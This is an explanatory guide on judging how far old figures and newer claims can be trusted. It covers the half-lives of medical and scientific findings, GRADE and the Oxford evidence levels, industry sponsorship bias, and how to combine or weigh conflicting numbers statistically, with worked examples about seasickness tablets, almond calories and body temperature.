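In this example, the old review is still reliable on whether the drug works, but its figure is a third too small. For numbers taken from medical reviews, the 5.5-year timescale is usually the more relevant of the two.

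The two studies differ in other ways too. One covers liver disease since 1945, and the other covers treatments from a period with far more trials. The liver panel was made up of specialists, while the people who looked for signals were not specialists in each topic. These differences could change either estimate, but they are unlikely to explain a 40-year gap.

New evidence seldom overturns the conclusion of a Cochrane review. In *The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, Bastian, Doust and colleagues followed 177 reviews that Cochrane had updated in 2003. The median number of studies in a review rose from eight to ten with that update, and reached 14 by 2018. Yet the 2003 update led to a major change of conclusion in only five of the reviews (2.8%).

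Vladika and colleagues found that a third of verdicts changed, a much higher share than Bastian's team found. But they counted every change, even one from too little information to a definite answer, while Bastian's team looked at one round of updates and counted only major changes. The higher figure therefore does not mean that a third of the old answers were wrong.

### Guidelines and recommendations

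Treatment guidelines tell doctors what to do, so they can go out of date even when every fact in them is correct. The available estimates again depend on what researchers counted:

| What they followed | What counted as out of date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 guidelines from a US government agency | New evidence and expert judgment called for an update | Half within 5.8 years |
| Guidelines from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England and Wales | The guideline was no longer current | 14% within 3 years, half within 5 |
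| 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines | A new trial or review might change the recommendation | 8% within 1 year, 19% within 3, 22% within 4 |
| 1,182 recommendations on COVID-19 | The editors updated or withdrew the recommendation | Half within about 2 years |

A whole guideline goes out of date faster than its parts, because one or two outdated recommendations can require a new edition. If the Spanish recommendations kept going out of date at the same pace, their half-life would be about 11 years, roughly twice that of the US and NICE guidelines. The Spanish guidelines had about 60 recommendations each, so most of the advice in an outdated guideline may still be good.

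Changes to recommendations can also be small. The Spanish team found 39,136 references and judged 69 important enough to trigger an update. These affected 25 of the 113 recommendations but reversed the direction of only one, on drug treatment for depression. Clinicians and methods experts agreed poorly on which references were important, so the 22% is a rough estimate.

How fast a claim goes out of date depends heavily on the speed of research in its field. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* covers guidelines that editors revised continually as evidence arrived. Recommendations about treatments had a median life of 354 days, compared with 739 days for those about how to organize services. Research on treatments was moving quickly, and a new trial can change the choice of a drug more easily than the layout of a clinic.

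The strength of the evidence also affects how long a recommendation lasts. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared successive editions of 11 American heart guidelines, looking only at the strongest class of recommendation, meaning that doctors should give a treatment or carry out a procedure. Of 619 such recommendations, the next edition kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and left out 10.8%, as summarized in *Preoperative management of antiplatelet drugs for a coronary artery stent*.

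| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept in the next edition |
|---|---|
| Several randomized trials | 90.5% |
| One randomized trial, or observational data | 81.0% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% |

Recommendations based on opinion disappeared or lost strength almost three times as often as those based on several trials. The liver study found no such advantage for single papers with better methods, probably because the results of several trials have already been checked against one another, while even a well-designed paper provides only one result.

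New studies seldom caused downgrades. According to Health Data Management's *Trials-Based Cardiac Best Practices Stand Test of Time*, many downgrades may have come from experts interpreting the same research differently. An assistant that only searches for new trials when checking an opinion-based recommendation could easily miss such a change.

*Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, a review of heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024, found that only 3% to 9% of recommendations had the highest level of evidence in some areas, including heart rhythm disorders and valve disease.

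### Measured quantities

Most physical constants don't change, so an old value goes out of date only when someone finds it was inaccurate. The stated uncertainty should indicate how far off the value is likely to be, but these uncertainties are often too small.

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) gives two examples of measurements that later work contradicted. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops move through air. Fifteen years later his result turned out to be 0.6% off, three times its standard deviation, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. In the second example, six teams had measured a quantity in particle physics by 1973, with reasonable agreement. Later and more accurate measurements all differed from the average of those six by about seven standard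 deviations, and nobody has found the reason in the experiments.

Similarly, measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometers per second below the modern one. The error was only 0.006%, but it was so much larger than the stated uncertainties that some physicists suggested the speed of light was changing over time. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) reproduces Henrion and Fischhoff's plot of the measurements from 1875 to 1958, in which the value repeatedly moves by much more than its error bars.

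One cause is the way laboratories estimate their errors. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that they often use a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating a measurement with the same equipment shows how much the readings scatter, but not whether the equipment is wrong in the same way every time. At the US standards institute, a ring that held samples in place slowly slipped over 35 years, and several half-lives measured there disagreed with other laboratories' values until someone noticed the slippage.

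Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined the problem on a much larger scale, using about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two values and u₁ and u₂ are their standard uncertainties. Libby's half-life for carbon-14, 5,568 ± 30 years, differs from the current value, 5,700 ± 30 years, by 132 years. The combined uncertainty is 42 years, so z is 3.1.

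If errors followed the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, a z above 3 would occur in fewer than three pairs out of a thousand. It is actually far more common:

| Kind of measurement | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 4.6% | 0.3% | 0.00006% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
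| Seven physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

A miss like Libby's is not unusual for nuclear data. Covering 95% of the differences between two nuclear measurements requires a margin of four times their combined uncertainty, about double what the bell curve suggests. Physical constants do especially badly, partly because measurements of Newton's gravitational constant notoriously disagree.

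Results disagree more in comparisons between laboratories than in any other group. In these comparisons, many laboratories measure the same thing, such as a sample of unknown age, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. Elsewhere, scientists usually know what value to expect, and they check a surprising result harder than an unsurprising one. Bailey also found that physics measurements agree better when they were made close together in time, which suggests shared expectations or shared methods. Three old results from the same few years may therefore be weaker evidence than three results spread over decades.

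Old data do not explain the disagreements. Almost all of the laboratory comparisons were less than 16 years old, and removing everything from before 2000 made little difference for most kinds of measurement. So the date of a measurement is a poor guide to whether its stated uncertainty is realistic.

Newer measurements tend to be more precise in physics. Uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics halve about every 15 years, and a new nuclear measurement typically has half the uncertainty of the best earlier one. In medicine, a new result is typically about 1.6 times as uncertain as the best earlier one, because halving the uncertainty can require almost four times as many patients. It is therefore fairly reasonable to prefer the newest measurement in nuclear physics, but in medicine the best old study is often still the most precise available.

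### From a class to a single figure

A half-life describes a class of claims, and one figure can belong to many classes. The figure for uranium-238's half-life dates from 1971. Applying the 45-year half-life of claims in liver medicine would give it a 43% chance of still standing in 2026, which is far too low for a constant that later work supports. The class should be as narrow as the data allow, and its definition of "out of date" should match the question.

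Even a well-chosen class usually mixes claims that last with claims that do not. In a class of 100 claims, for example, 40 might be permanent and 60 might have a half-life of ten years. After 26 years about 50 would be left, so the class has a half-life of 26 years, although no single claim in it does. Of those 50 survivors, 40 are permanent. The formula would give each survivor a 50% chance of lasting another 26 years, but the true figure is 83%. For a new claim with a ten-year half-life, the formula gives a 77% chance of lasting ten years, when the true chance is 50%.

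Evidence of which kind of claim one has is therefore more useful than the class average. The studies above suggest some signs, such as several trials behind a recommendation, agreement among the trials in a review, and little new research in the field.

A figure's age should also be counted from the last time someone competent confirmed it, because a half-life estimates what may have changed since that check. For example, a team might publish a review in 1998, search the literature again in 2024 and find nothing to change the result. With a half-life of 5.5 years, the chance that no signal has appeared is 3% if we count 28 years from the original review, but 78% if we count two years from the new search.

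Copying the number into a new edition or web page does not make it more up to date, and a partial check does so only for the problems it could have found. A search for new trials, for example, would not reveal that one of the old trials had used invented data.

By the end of 2018, the Cochrane reviews that Bastian and colleagues followed had gone a median of seven years without an update. If the half-life is 5.5 years, about 41% of reviews that old would still have no signal for updating, and most of the others would probably keep their main conclusion after an update.

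## Judging the evidence behind each source

A figure in a slow-moving field can stand unchallenged for decades with almost no evidence behind it, as the lethal dose of nicotine did. The assistant therefore has to check the evidence for each of its two numbers. Medicine has the most developed methods for this, and the Oxford levels and GRADE are the best known.

### The Oxford levels

The Oxford levels are an evidence hierarchy that helps a busy reader decide where to look first. Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence*, rank the likely best evidence for seven kinds of question. The ranking depends on the question, as two of the seven show:

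| Level | Does this treatment help? | How common is the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of randomized trials, or an n-of-1 trial | Local and current random surveys, or a census |
| 2 | Randomized trial, or observational study with a dramatic effect | Systematic review of surveys that can be matched to local circumstances |
| 3 | Study with a comparison group but no randomization | Local survey without random sampling |
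| 4 | Case series, case-control study, or comparison with past patients | Case series |
| 5 | Reasoning from how the body works | None |

An n-of-1 trial tests treatments on a single patient, who takes them at different times in random order.

The introduction to the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Levels of Evidence* table (2011) compares the levels to five boxes. Someone with only a few minutes opens the top box and moves to the next only if it is empty. In January 2010, a search of the medical database PubMed for warfarin, a blood thinner, and atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, found 2,175 articles. A filter for randomized trials left seven, and it makes sense to read those first.

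A higher-ranked type of study does not always provide stronger evidence. The centre warns that an observational study with a dramatic effect can be stronger evidence than a review of a few inconclusive trials. Readers can also move a study down a level for poor quality or up a level for a large effect.

The levels are not useful for many figures. Kobert's and Mayer's estimates of the lethal dose of nicotine would both be in the bottom two levels, although Mayer's evidence is far better.

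### GRADE, step by step

Reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain an answer is. More than 120 organizations endorse or use it. Reviewers rate all the studies of each outcome together, so the same trials can give high certainty about deaths and low certainty about quality of life.

The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as confidence that the true value lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Anyone checking a figure needs certainty about the range, because evidence that strongly supports the claim that a drug prevents strokes may only weakly support the claim that it prevents 20% of them.

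Randomized trials start at high certainty. Other studies of treatments start at low, because people who receive a treatment without randomization often differ in other ways from people who don't receive it. Reviewers who use a detailed checklist called ROBINS-I instead start every study at high, but they normally take two levels off the non-randomized ones, which brings those down to low (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*).

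**Reasons to rate down.** Reviewers look for five problems. A serious problem usually costs one level and a very serious one costs two.

- *Risk of bias* means flaws in how researchers ran a study, such as losing track of many patients. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, give the example of steroids for pneumonia. Three trials at low risk of bias found that steroids shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, while six at high risk found 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the three better trials, and so had no need to lower the rating.
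- *Inconsistency* means that studies give widely different results and nobody can explain why.
- *Indirectness* means that the studies answer a somewhat different question, because they had other patients, doses, comparisons or outcomes.
- *Imprecision* means that the studies had too few people or events to pin the effect down. A typical sign is a confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, that includes both no effect and an important one.
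- *Publication bias* means that studies with unwelcome results probably exist but never appeared.

Evidence from sound non-randomized studies can be rated up one level if one group's risk is more than twice or less than half the other's, and two levels if it is more than five times or less than a fifth, because hidden differences between the groups seldom produce effects that large. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, which is enough for one level.

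A rating can also rise if larger doses have larger effects, though this can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee. Smoking explained the pattern, because the heaviest smokers also drank the most coffee. Schünemann and colleagues list one more reason to raise a rating, which is that the effect showed up even though the likely biases would have hidden it.

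**The final grade** is high, moderate, low or very low.

The starting levels depend on whether a study was randomized, so they don't apply to physical constants, but the five problems carry over well. The faulty dilution in the 2012 samarium experiment introduced bias. The remaining samarium values are inconsistent, and a lethal dose for rats is indirect evidence about people.

### Where the age of evidence comes in

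Neither system has a rule that old evidence counts for less. The GRADE Working Group's current requirements, updated in 2023, list the five problems and the three reasons to rate up as things to consider, but not age. The Oxford table specifies current evidence only for how common a problem is, which can be expected to change over time. Even an excellent survey of childhood asthma from 1990 shows only how common it was then.

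Age does matter in GRADE when the world has changed since the study, and reviewers then treat it as indirectness. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, give several examples:

- **The disease changed.** Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19. The omicron variant then altered the part of the virus that the drugs attach to, and in laboratory tests they worked far less well. A World Health Organization panel decided that the trials had become very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. The trials were about two years old at most.
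- **The device changed.** Early continuous glucose monitors, from the late 1990s, lasted a few days. Later ones last weeks or months, and some control an insulin pump. Guideline panels have had to choose between leaving out the old studies and including them at lower certainty.
- **The alternative changed.** A trial may show that a drug beats a treatment that no good doctor would now choose.

Some of these mismatches justify a lower rating more often than others. Guyatt and colleagues consider a difference in patients unlikely to do so, because the relative effect of a treatment tends to be similar across groups. A poor comparison treatment is a more common reason, and the most common is a stand-in outcome, such as bone density in place of fractures.

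An old trial's relative figure can therefore stay accurate after its absolute figure is out of date. A drug that cuts a risk by a quarter would lower an 80% risk to 60%, an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points. If better general care has since reduced the risk to 20%, the same drug lowers it to 15%, a reduction of only five points.

GRADE's own instructions have also aged. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shorter version of the method, partly because 20 years of separate papers had left the guidance badly organized and out of date. A new online book is also replacing the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook*, and a label at the top of each outdated chapter links to the new version. An assistant that quotes the Handbook should look for that label.

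### An old trial and a new product page

Suppose a user asks how well a certain tablet prevents seasickness. The assistant finds two sources, both invented for this example.

The first is a 1985 trial in which researchers randomly assigned 480 naval cadets to the tablet and 480 to an identical dummy, then followed nearly all of them through a rough crossing. Of those on the tablet, 144 were sick (30%), against 288 on the dummy (60%). The tablet halved the risk, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 42% to 57%.

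The second source is the manufacturer's web page from this year. It describes the tablet as "90% effective" because 45 of 50 customers who answered a survey had not been sick.

| | Trial from 1985 | Product page from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High, because it was randomized | Low, because it was not |
| Risk of bias | No change: identical dummy, few dropouts | Down: no comparison group, and satisfied customers may be likelier to reply |
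| Inconsistency | No change: only one study | No change: only one survey |
| Indirectness | No change, unless the tablet itself has changed | Down: unknown doses and sea conditions |
| Imprecision | No change: 432 people were sick | Down: 50 replies |
| Publication bias | None detected | Strongly suspected: the seller chose what to publish |
| Reasons to rate up | Not needed | None: there is no effect to calculate |
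| Final grade | High | Very low |

The trial's age affects only one row, the one on whether today's tablet has the same ingredients and dose as the tablet tested. If either differs, the trial's rating drops to moderate or lower.

The 50% and 90% figures also measure different things, and much of the apparent conflict between them disappears once the assistant has written down what each is a percentage of. The manufacturer counted people who were not sick. By that measure, the old trial's result is 70% with the tablet and 40% with the dummy. The manufacturer had no comparison group, so nobody can work out how many of the 45 customers would have been fine anyway, and on a calm sea it might have been all of them.

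### Are hierarchies too mechanical?

Critics have long complained that evidence hierarchies rank evidence by the type of study and ignore how well it fits the question. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine concedes that people have used them "somewhat inflexibly". Nobody has run a randomized trial of insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, because patients did so badly without it and recover so quickly with it. A strict ranking by study type would put the evidence for insulin below a small, poorly run trial of a cold remedy.

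Under GRADE, the study type sets only the starting level of the rating. Core GRADE 4 gives an example of evidence that deserves a high rating without a comparison group. Researchers used the records of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy and counted those admitted to hospital within 30 days for intestinal bleeding (1.64 per 1,000) or perforation (0.85 per 1,000). These events are so rare in people who have not had the procedure that a control group would add very little. The manufacturer's survey also lacked a control group, but it needed one because many passengers avoid seasickness without a tablet.

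This is a good answer to the charge of rigidity, but the flexibility means that two careful people can give the same evidence different grades. Reviewers must decide how many flaws put a study at high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues describe three teams that set the limit at one, two and three flaws. They think one or two is reasonable, and they admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

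A doctor or researcher who wrote to the *BMJ* in response to *Why Core GRADE is needed* raised the opposite concern, arguing that people often use GRADE to make flawed trials look credible. A grade can do that if it appears without its reasons, so an assistant should give both, for example "low certainty, because there was no comparison group".

Study type is still somewhat informative. In the American heart guidelines, recommendations backed by several trials were more likely to last than those based on opinion. When time is short, study type is a reasonable starting point if the reader is willing to revise that first judgment.

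### Rules for people who are not specialists

Most people who compare sources have no training in GRADE, and many work from simpler rules. Wikipedia's rules are among the most widely used, because volunteers apply them to thousands of medical articles.

Under the site's guideline on medical sources, editors should prefer reviews and professional guidelines to single studies. They should look for reviews from the last five years or so, ideally the last two or three. The guideline relaxes this limit in areas where little progress is being made or few reviews appear. It also makes exceptions for sections on history, and for Cochrane reviews and NICE guidelines, on the grounds that their publishers re-examine them periodically. The exception for Cochrane seems generous, since Vladika and colleagues found that most of the reviews in their collection had never been updated.

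An old study that recent reviews ignore is doubtful under this guideline, but editors may mention one that other researchers have repeated and often cite. Wikipedia's general guideline on sources also warns about material that is too new, and suggests that when a single new study claims to overturn a long-standing consensus, editors wait until the work is repeated or reviewed. The fixed limits of five or ten years that some universities teach don't protect against this recency bias.

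Wikipedia's five-year limit applies to the review, so a review from 2025 can include trials from 1975. Applying the limit to the trials would be a serious mistake. In *Rapid evidence synthesis approach for limits on the search date*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) took about 29,000 meta-analyses of at least five studies each from Cochrane reviews. They dropped the older studies, measuring age from the newest study in each meta-analysis, and recalculated the results.

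| Studies kept | Results within 5% of the full analysis |
|---|---|
| Last 20 years | More than 80% |
| Last 15 years | 78% |
| Last 10 years | 61% |
| Last 7 years | 47% |
| Last 5 years | 36% |
| Last 3 years | 25% |

With a ten-year limit, the effect changed direction in 7% of the meta-analyses, so a treatment that had seemed to help now seemed to harm, or the reverse. With a three-year limit, this happened in 18%. Most of these changes probably occurred because discarding data makes any result less stable, though some could be improvements if treatment had changed and the newer trials were the better guide.

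Cochrane avoids this problem by dating each review by its search. If authors searched several databases on different days, they record the earliest day. The date shows how up to date the review's coverage is, regardless of the age of the trials.

### How to read a promotional source

The best evidence on how much a publisher's financial interest matters comes from research on drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies with studies funded by others.

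| What they compared | Sponsored against other studies: risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on benefit favored the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Results on harm favored the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favored the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Blinding was satisfactory | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

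Sponsored studies favor a product modestly more often than independent ones do. If 50 of 100 independent studies favored it, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to show whether sponsorship affects those findings. The reviewers rated their evidence as moderate for results on benefit, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, and they did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks don't detect the cause of the bias in their results.

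Part of the cause is probably what companies choose to study and publish. Eight trials compared newer antipsychotic drugs with an older one, haloperidol, at 20 milligrams a day, which is well above the recommended dose, so the new drugs seemed to have fewer side effects. A trial like this can mislead even if its randomization and blinding are flawless. Under GRADE, this problem would count as indirectness.

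Unpublished studies are harder to detect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had records of 74 antidepressant trials and considered 38 of them positive. Companies published 37 of those 38. Of the 36 the agency considered negative or questionable, companies did not publish 22 and published 11 as if they were positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, although the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

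These findings suggest what to ask about a promotional page:

- **Who paid?** The funding statement is usually at the end of a paper. On a web page, the assistant should check who owns the site and whether it sells the product.
- **What did anyone measure?** A page may cite a real study of a different dose, of rats, or of a blood marker in place of an illness. The comparison matters too, as haloperidol shows.
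- **Is the method there?** A reader should be able to find out how many people took part, for how long, and what the researchers compared. If none of this is available, the number cannot be graded above very low, whoever published it.
- **Are other pages copies?** Ten shops that repeat one manufacturer's figure are one source. Identical wording or the same unusual decimal often gives this away.

Asking all of these questions matters more than their order. A reader who stops after asking who funded a source will sometimes reject the better figure.

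### The calories in an almond

The energy figures on food labels go back to Wilbur Atwater, an American chemist who studied around 1900 how much energy people get from food. The calculation starts with the heat that a food releases when it burns and subtracts what the body loses. A gram of fat releases about 9.4 kilocalories (the "calories" on a label), and people absorb about 95% of it:

9.4 × 0.95 ≈ 8.9

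For protein, another 1.25 kilocalories per gram are lost in urine:

(5.65 − 1.25) × 0.92 ≈ 4.0

Carbohydrate, like protein, provides about 4 kilocalories per gram. Labels still use the rounded factors of 9 for fat and 4 each for protein and carbohydrate. Almonds are about half fat, so these factors give roughly 6 kilocalories per gram, or about 170 in a 28-gram handful.

In 2012 Janet Novotny, Sarah Gebauer and David Baer of the US Department of Agriculture published a newer, lower figure in *Discrepancy between the Atwater factor predicted and empirically measured energy values of almonds in human diets*. Eighteen healthy adults ate three controlled diets in turn, with no almonds, 42 grams a day or 84 grams a day. The team measured the energy in the food and in the volunteers' feces and urine to work out how much of the almonds' energy had stayed in the body. They got 4.6 kilocalories per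 gram, or 129 per handful, which would make the label about 32% too high.

The Almond Board of California, which promotes almonds, helped pay for the study and has an interest in a lower calorie count. An assistant that took the funding as proof that the study was wrong would answer 170 without examining the study further.

The rest of the checks favor the study. The researchers measured the quantity directly in people and described their method. Each volunteer served as their own comparison. The outcome was the heat released by burning samples, which leaves less room for wishful thinking than a questionnaire does.

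There is also a plausible reason for the difference. Atwater's factors are averages for mixed diets, in which people absorb nearly all the fat. The fat in a whole almond sits inside tough cell walls, and chewing leaves many of them unbroken, so some of the fat passes through the body. If this is right, grinding the almonds should remove the difference. Much the same team tested that in 2016 and found about 4.4 kilocalories per gram for whole raw almonds, 4.9 for whole roasted ones, 5.0 for chopped ones and 6.5 for almond butter, which is close to the value calculated from Atwater's factors.

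Some doubts remain because the group was small (eighteen people), the follow-up came from the same laboratory, and GRADE associates small, industry-funded studies with publication bias. A moderate grade seems fair, and a measurement by a team with no industry ties would be more useful than another from this team.

The old factors still stand in general. They work reasonably well for a whole diet, and a label that gives 170 follows the accepted method. About 130 is the better estimate of the energy a handful of whole almonds provides, but the old calculation will do for almond butter.

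### What a weak source can still do

The assistant can still find something it should check on a page whose number deserves no weight. For instance, the seasickness tablet's manufacturer might mention on its page that a new version contains half the old dose. Its "90% effective" claim is still worthless, but the company is well placed to know what it puts in its tablets. If the official product information confirms the change, the 1985 trial becomes indirect evidence about the tablets now on sale, and its grade falls.

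News items, blogs and forum posts can be useful in the same way, because they often mention an event before reference works catch up. Where to go next depends on the event:

| What the weak source mentions | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| A product recall | The regulator's or manufacturer's recall notice |
| A retraction or correction | The notice on the journal's own page |
| A new measurement | The paper that reports it, including its method and funding |
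| A changed guideline or definition | The current document from the body that issues it |

Once the assistant has the primary document, it should weigh that document and not the weak source. A blog post about the almond study and the study itself count as one piece of evidence. The post may also get details wrong, for example by applying the result for whole almonds to almond butter.

If a search finds no recall notice, that is fairly strong evidence against a claimed recall when the regulator keeps a complete public list, but weak evidence when the product is sold in a country whose records the assistant cannot search. A new measurement that nobody can trace to a source should not change the established figure. If the claim concerns safety, the assistant should still mention the unconfirmed report and say where the user can check it, because continuing to take a recalled medicine is far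 riskier than spending five minutes looking it up.

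## Combining an old figure and a newer claim by arithmetic

Grades show which of two sources deserves more trust, but they don't produce a combined figure. An assistant can calculate one by weighting each source by how far its figure is likely to be from the truth today. The inputs are usually rough guesses, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing which guesses the answer depends on.

Suppose a careful study measured some quantity 40 years ago and got 100 ± 2. A web page from this year gives 110 ± 1, but similar pages have typically been wrong by about 10. The number after each ± is a standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error.

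### Why a precise measurement gets more weight

The *variance* of a measurement is the average of its squared error over many repetitions, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The old study has a standard deviation of 2, so its variance is 4.

Variances are convenient because they add when errors are independent. Suppose one error is equally likely to be +3 or −3, and another is equally likely to be +4 or −4. Their sum is equally likely to be 7, 1, −1 or −7. The squares of those sums are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, the sum of the two errors' variances, 9 and 16.

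If the new source gets a share w of the weight, the old one gets 1 − w. Multiplying a number by w multiplies its variance by w², so

variance of the weighted average = w² × V_new + (1 − w)² × V_old

If we take both stated errors at face value for now, V_old is 4 and V_new is 1. A plain average (w = 0.5) has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the new number alone. Giving the new number a share of 0.8 lowers the variance to 0.8.

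The best share can be found without trial and error. Moving a tiny bit of weight from the old source to the new one raises the first term in proportion to w × V_new and lowers the second in proportion to (1 − w) × V_old. It pays to keep moving weight until the two effects are equal:

w × V_new = (1 − w) × V_old

w = V_old / (V_old + V_new)

Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting because each source's weight is proportional to one over its variance. The variance of the result is V_old × V_new / (V_old + V_new), which is always smaller than either variance alone. Evaluators used this method to combine five measurements of carbon-14's half-life.

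If the stated errors are taken at face value, the new page gets 80% of the weight and the estimate is 108.0 ± 0.9. This is a poor answer, because a weak source can outweigh a careful study just by stating a small error. The rule assumes that errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, and that the stated errors reflect the real uncertainty.

### Adding drift and bias

The remedy is to use the variance that each number really has as an estimate of today's value:

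V_old = σ² + qt

V_new = s² + b²

Here σ is the error of the old measurement and t is its age in years. The drift rate q is the yearly increase in variance because the quantity itself may have changed. The new source has a stated error s and a likely bias b, the typical size of the mistakes that s leaves out.

In the example, V_new is 1 + 100 = 101. The table shows the result with no drift and with q = 2.25, which means a typical change of 1.5 a year.

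| What the weights include | V_old | V_new | Weight of the new source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated errors only | 4 | 1 | 80% | 108.0 ± 0.9 |
| Bias, no drift | 4 | 101 | 3.8% | 100.4 ± 2.0 |
| Bias and 40 years of drift | 94 | 101 | 48% | 104.8 ± 7.0 |

Without drift, the page barely changes the estimate. With drift, the page gets almost half the weight because the old figure has become a poor guide to the present, even though the page is no more reliable than before. The uncertainty of ± 7.0 is wide for the same reason. The two weights are equal when 4 + 2.25t = 101, which happens after about 43 years.

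The qt term treats drift as a series of independent yearly changes, some up and some down. Because many of them cancel, 40 changes of about 1.5 add up to a typical total of 9.5 rather than 60. If the quantity is instead known to rise steadily by 0.1 a year, the reader should first raise the old figure from 100 to 104, then add only the uncertainty about the trend to the variance. The reader should also correct for a bias with a known direction before weighting. If sellers' pages usually overstate a quantity by 8, for example, the reader should subtract 8 from their figure.

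### How badly do the two numbers conflict?

Bailey's z is the difference between two results divided by their combined uncertainty, and it shows whether the gap needs an explanation. The two numbers differ by 10, and their stated errors give a combined uncertainty of √5, so z is about 4.5. Errors of that size would almost never produce such a gap. With the likely bias included, the combined uncertainty rises to √105 and z falls to about 1, which is ordinary. The two numbers seemed to contradict each other because the page's stated error was only 1.

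If a page is often wrong by 10, readers can't use it to distinguish 100 from 110. It hardly tests the old figure, so a small z does not mean that the page supports that figure.

Anyone can make a conflict disappear by choosing a large enough bias, b. In the example, b is 10, which happens to equal the gap between the two numbers. That is legitimate only if the 10 comes from the record of similar pages. A reader who looks at the gap first and then picks a bias to cover it has assumed that the old figure is right.

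### When one number is simply mistaken

Averaging makes sense when both numbers are reasonable estimates of the same quantity, but not when one is a misprint, a guess or a value for something else. Kobert put the lethal dose of nicotine at 60 milligrams, and the bottom of Mayer's range is 500. Their average is 280, a dose that neither the old self-experiments nor the fatal poisonings suggest.

In such a case it is better to ask how likely the old figure is to be right, and Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

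new odds that the figure is right = old odds × (chance of the contrary report if the figure is right) / (chance of the report if it is wrong)

Suppose the reader starts out 90% confident that the old figure is right, which is odds of 9 to 1. If contrary reports like this one are twice as likely when the figure is wrong as when it is right, the odds become 9 to 2, and the reader's confidence falls to 9/11, or 82%. If they are thirty times as likely, the odds become 9 to 30, and confidence falls to 9/39, or 23%.

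An unsourced web page should probably get a factor near the lower one, since people post wrong numbers online even when the established figure is correct. A careful remeasurement by another laboratory could easily warrant a factor of thirty or more. A page and its copies should count only once. Treating ten copies as independent reports, with a factor of two each, would multiply the odds against the old figure by 1,024 and leave less than 1% confidence in it.

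If the old figure has an 82% chance of being right, the best single answer is still 100, given with a little less confidence. Adjusting it to 102 would be wrong under both explanations. If the chance is only 23%, the old figure is probably wrong, but 110 could be wrong too, as the retracted samarium half-life showed.

The variances can also supply the factor. Suppose that if the old figure is wrong, the true value lies somewhere around 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Each explanation then predicts a bell curve of possible reports, and the height of the curve at a distance d from its center is proportional to

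(1 / √V) × e^(−d² / 2V)

where V is the total variance. For a careful new measurement of 110 ± 1 with no drift, V is 4 + 1 = 5 if the old figure is right and 400 + 1 = 401 if it is wrong. The second curve is about 2,200 times as high at 110, so 90% trust falls to 0.4%. For the weak page, the two variances are 105 and 501, and the curve for a correct old figure is 1.5 times as high. Trust goes up slightly, from 90% to 93%.

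That increase makes sense because if the old figure were badly wrong, a report even further from 100 would have been fairly likely, whereas 110 is about what one would expect from a sloppy page when the true value is 100. The same number can therefore nearly destroy confidence in an old figure or leave it intact, depending on who measured it.

Statisticians use much the same idea in clinical trials. *From priors to performance* (2026) compares several ways of using earlier data, including one that mixes a summary of the earlier studies with a vague alternative. The new data then adjust the summary's weight. If the new results are far from the old ones, most of the weight shifts to the vague alternative, so the old studies lose most of their influence.

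### Has the human body cooled?

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap between old and new figures for average body temperature is drift. From 1851, the German doctor Carl Wunderlich took the armpit temperatures of about 25,000 patients in Leipzig and arrived at an average of 37 °C (98.6 °F). That figure has been the standard for more than a century (Khudaverdyan, 2026, *The Myth of 98.6° Fahrenheit*). Modern averages are lower, ranging from 36.0 to 36.8 °C in the reviews and studies listed in *One size does not fit all*.

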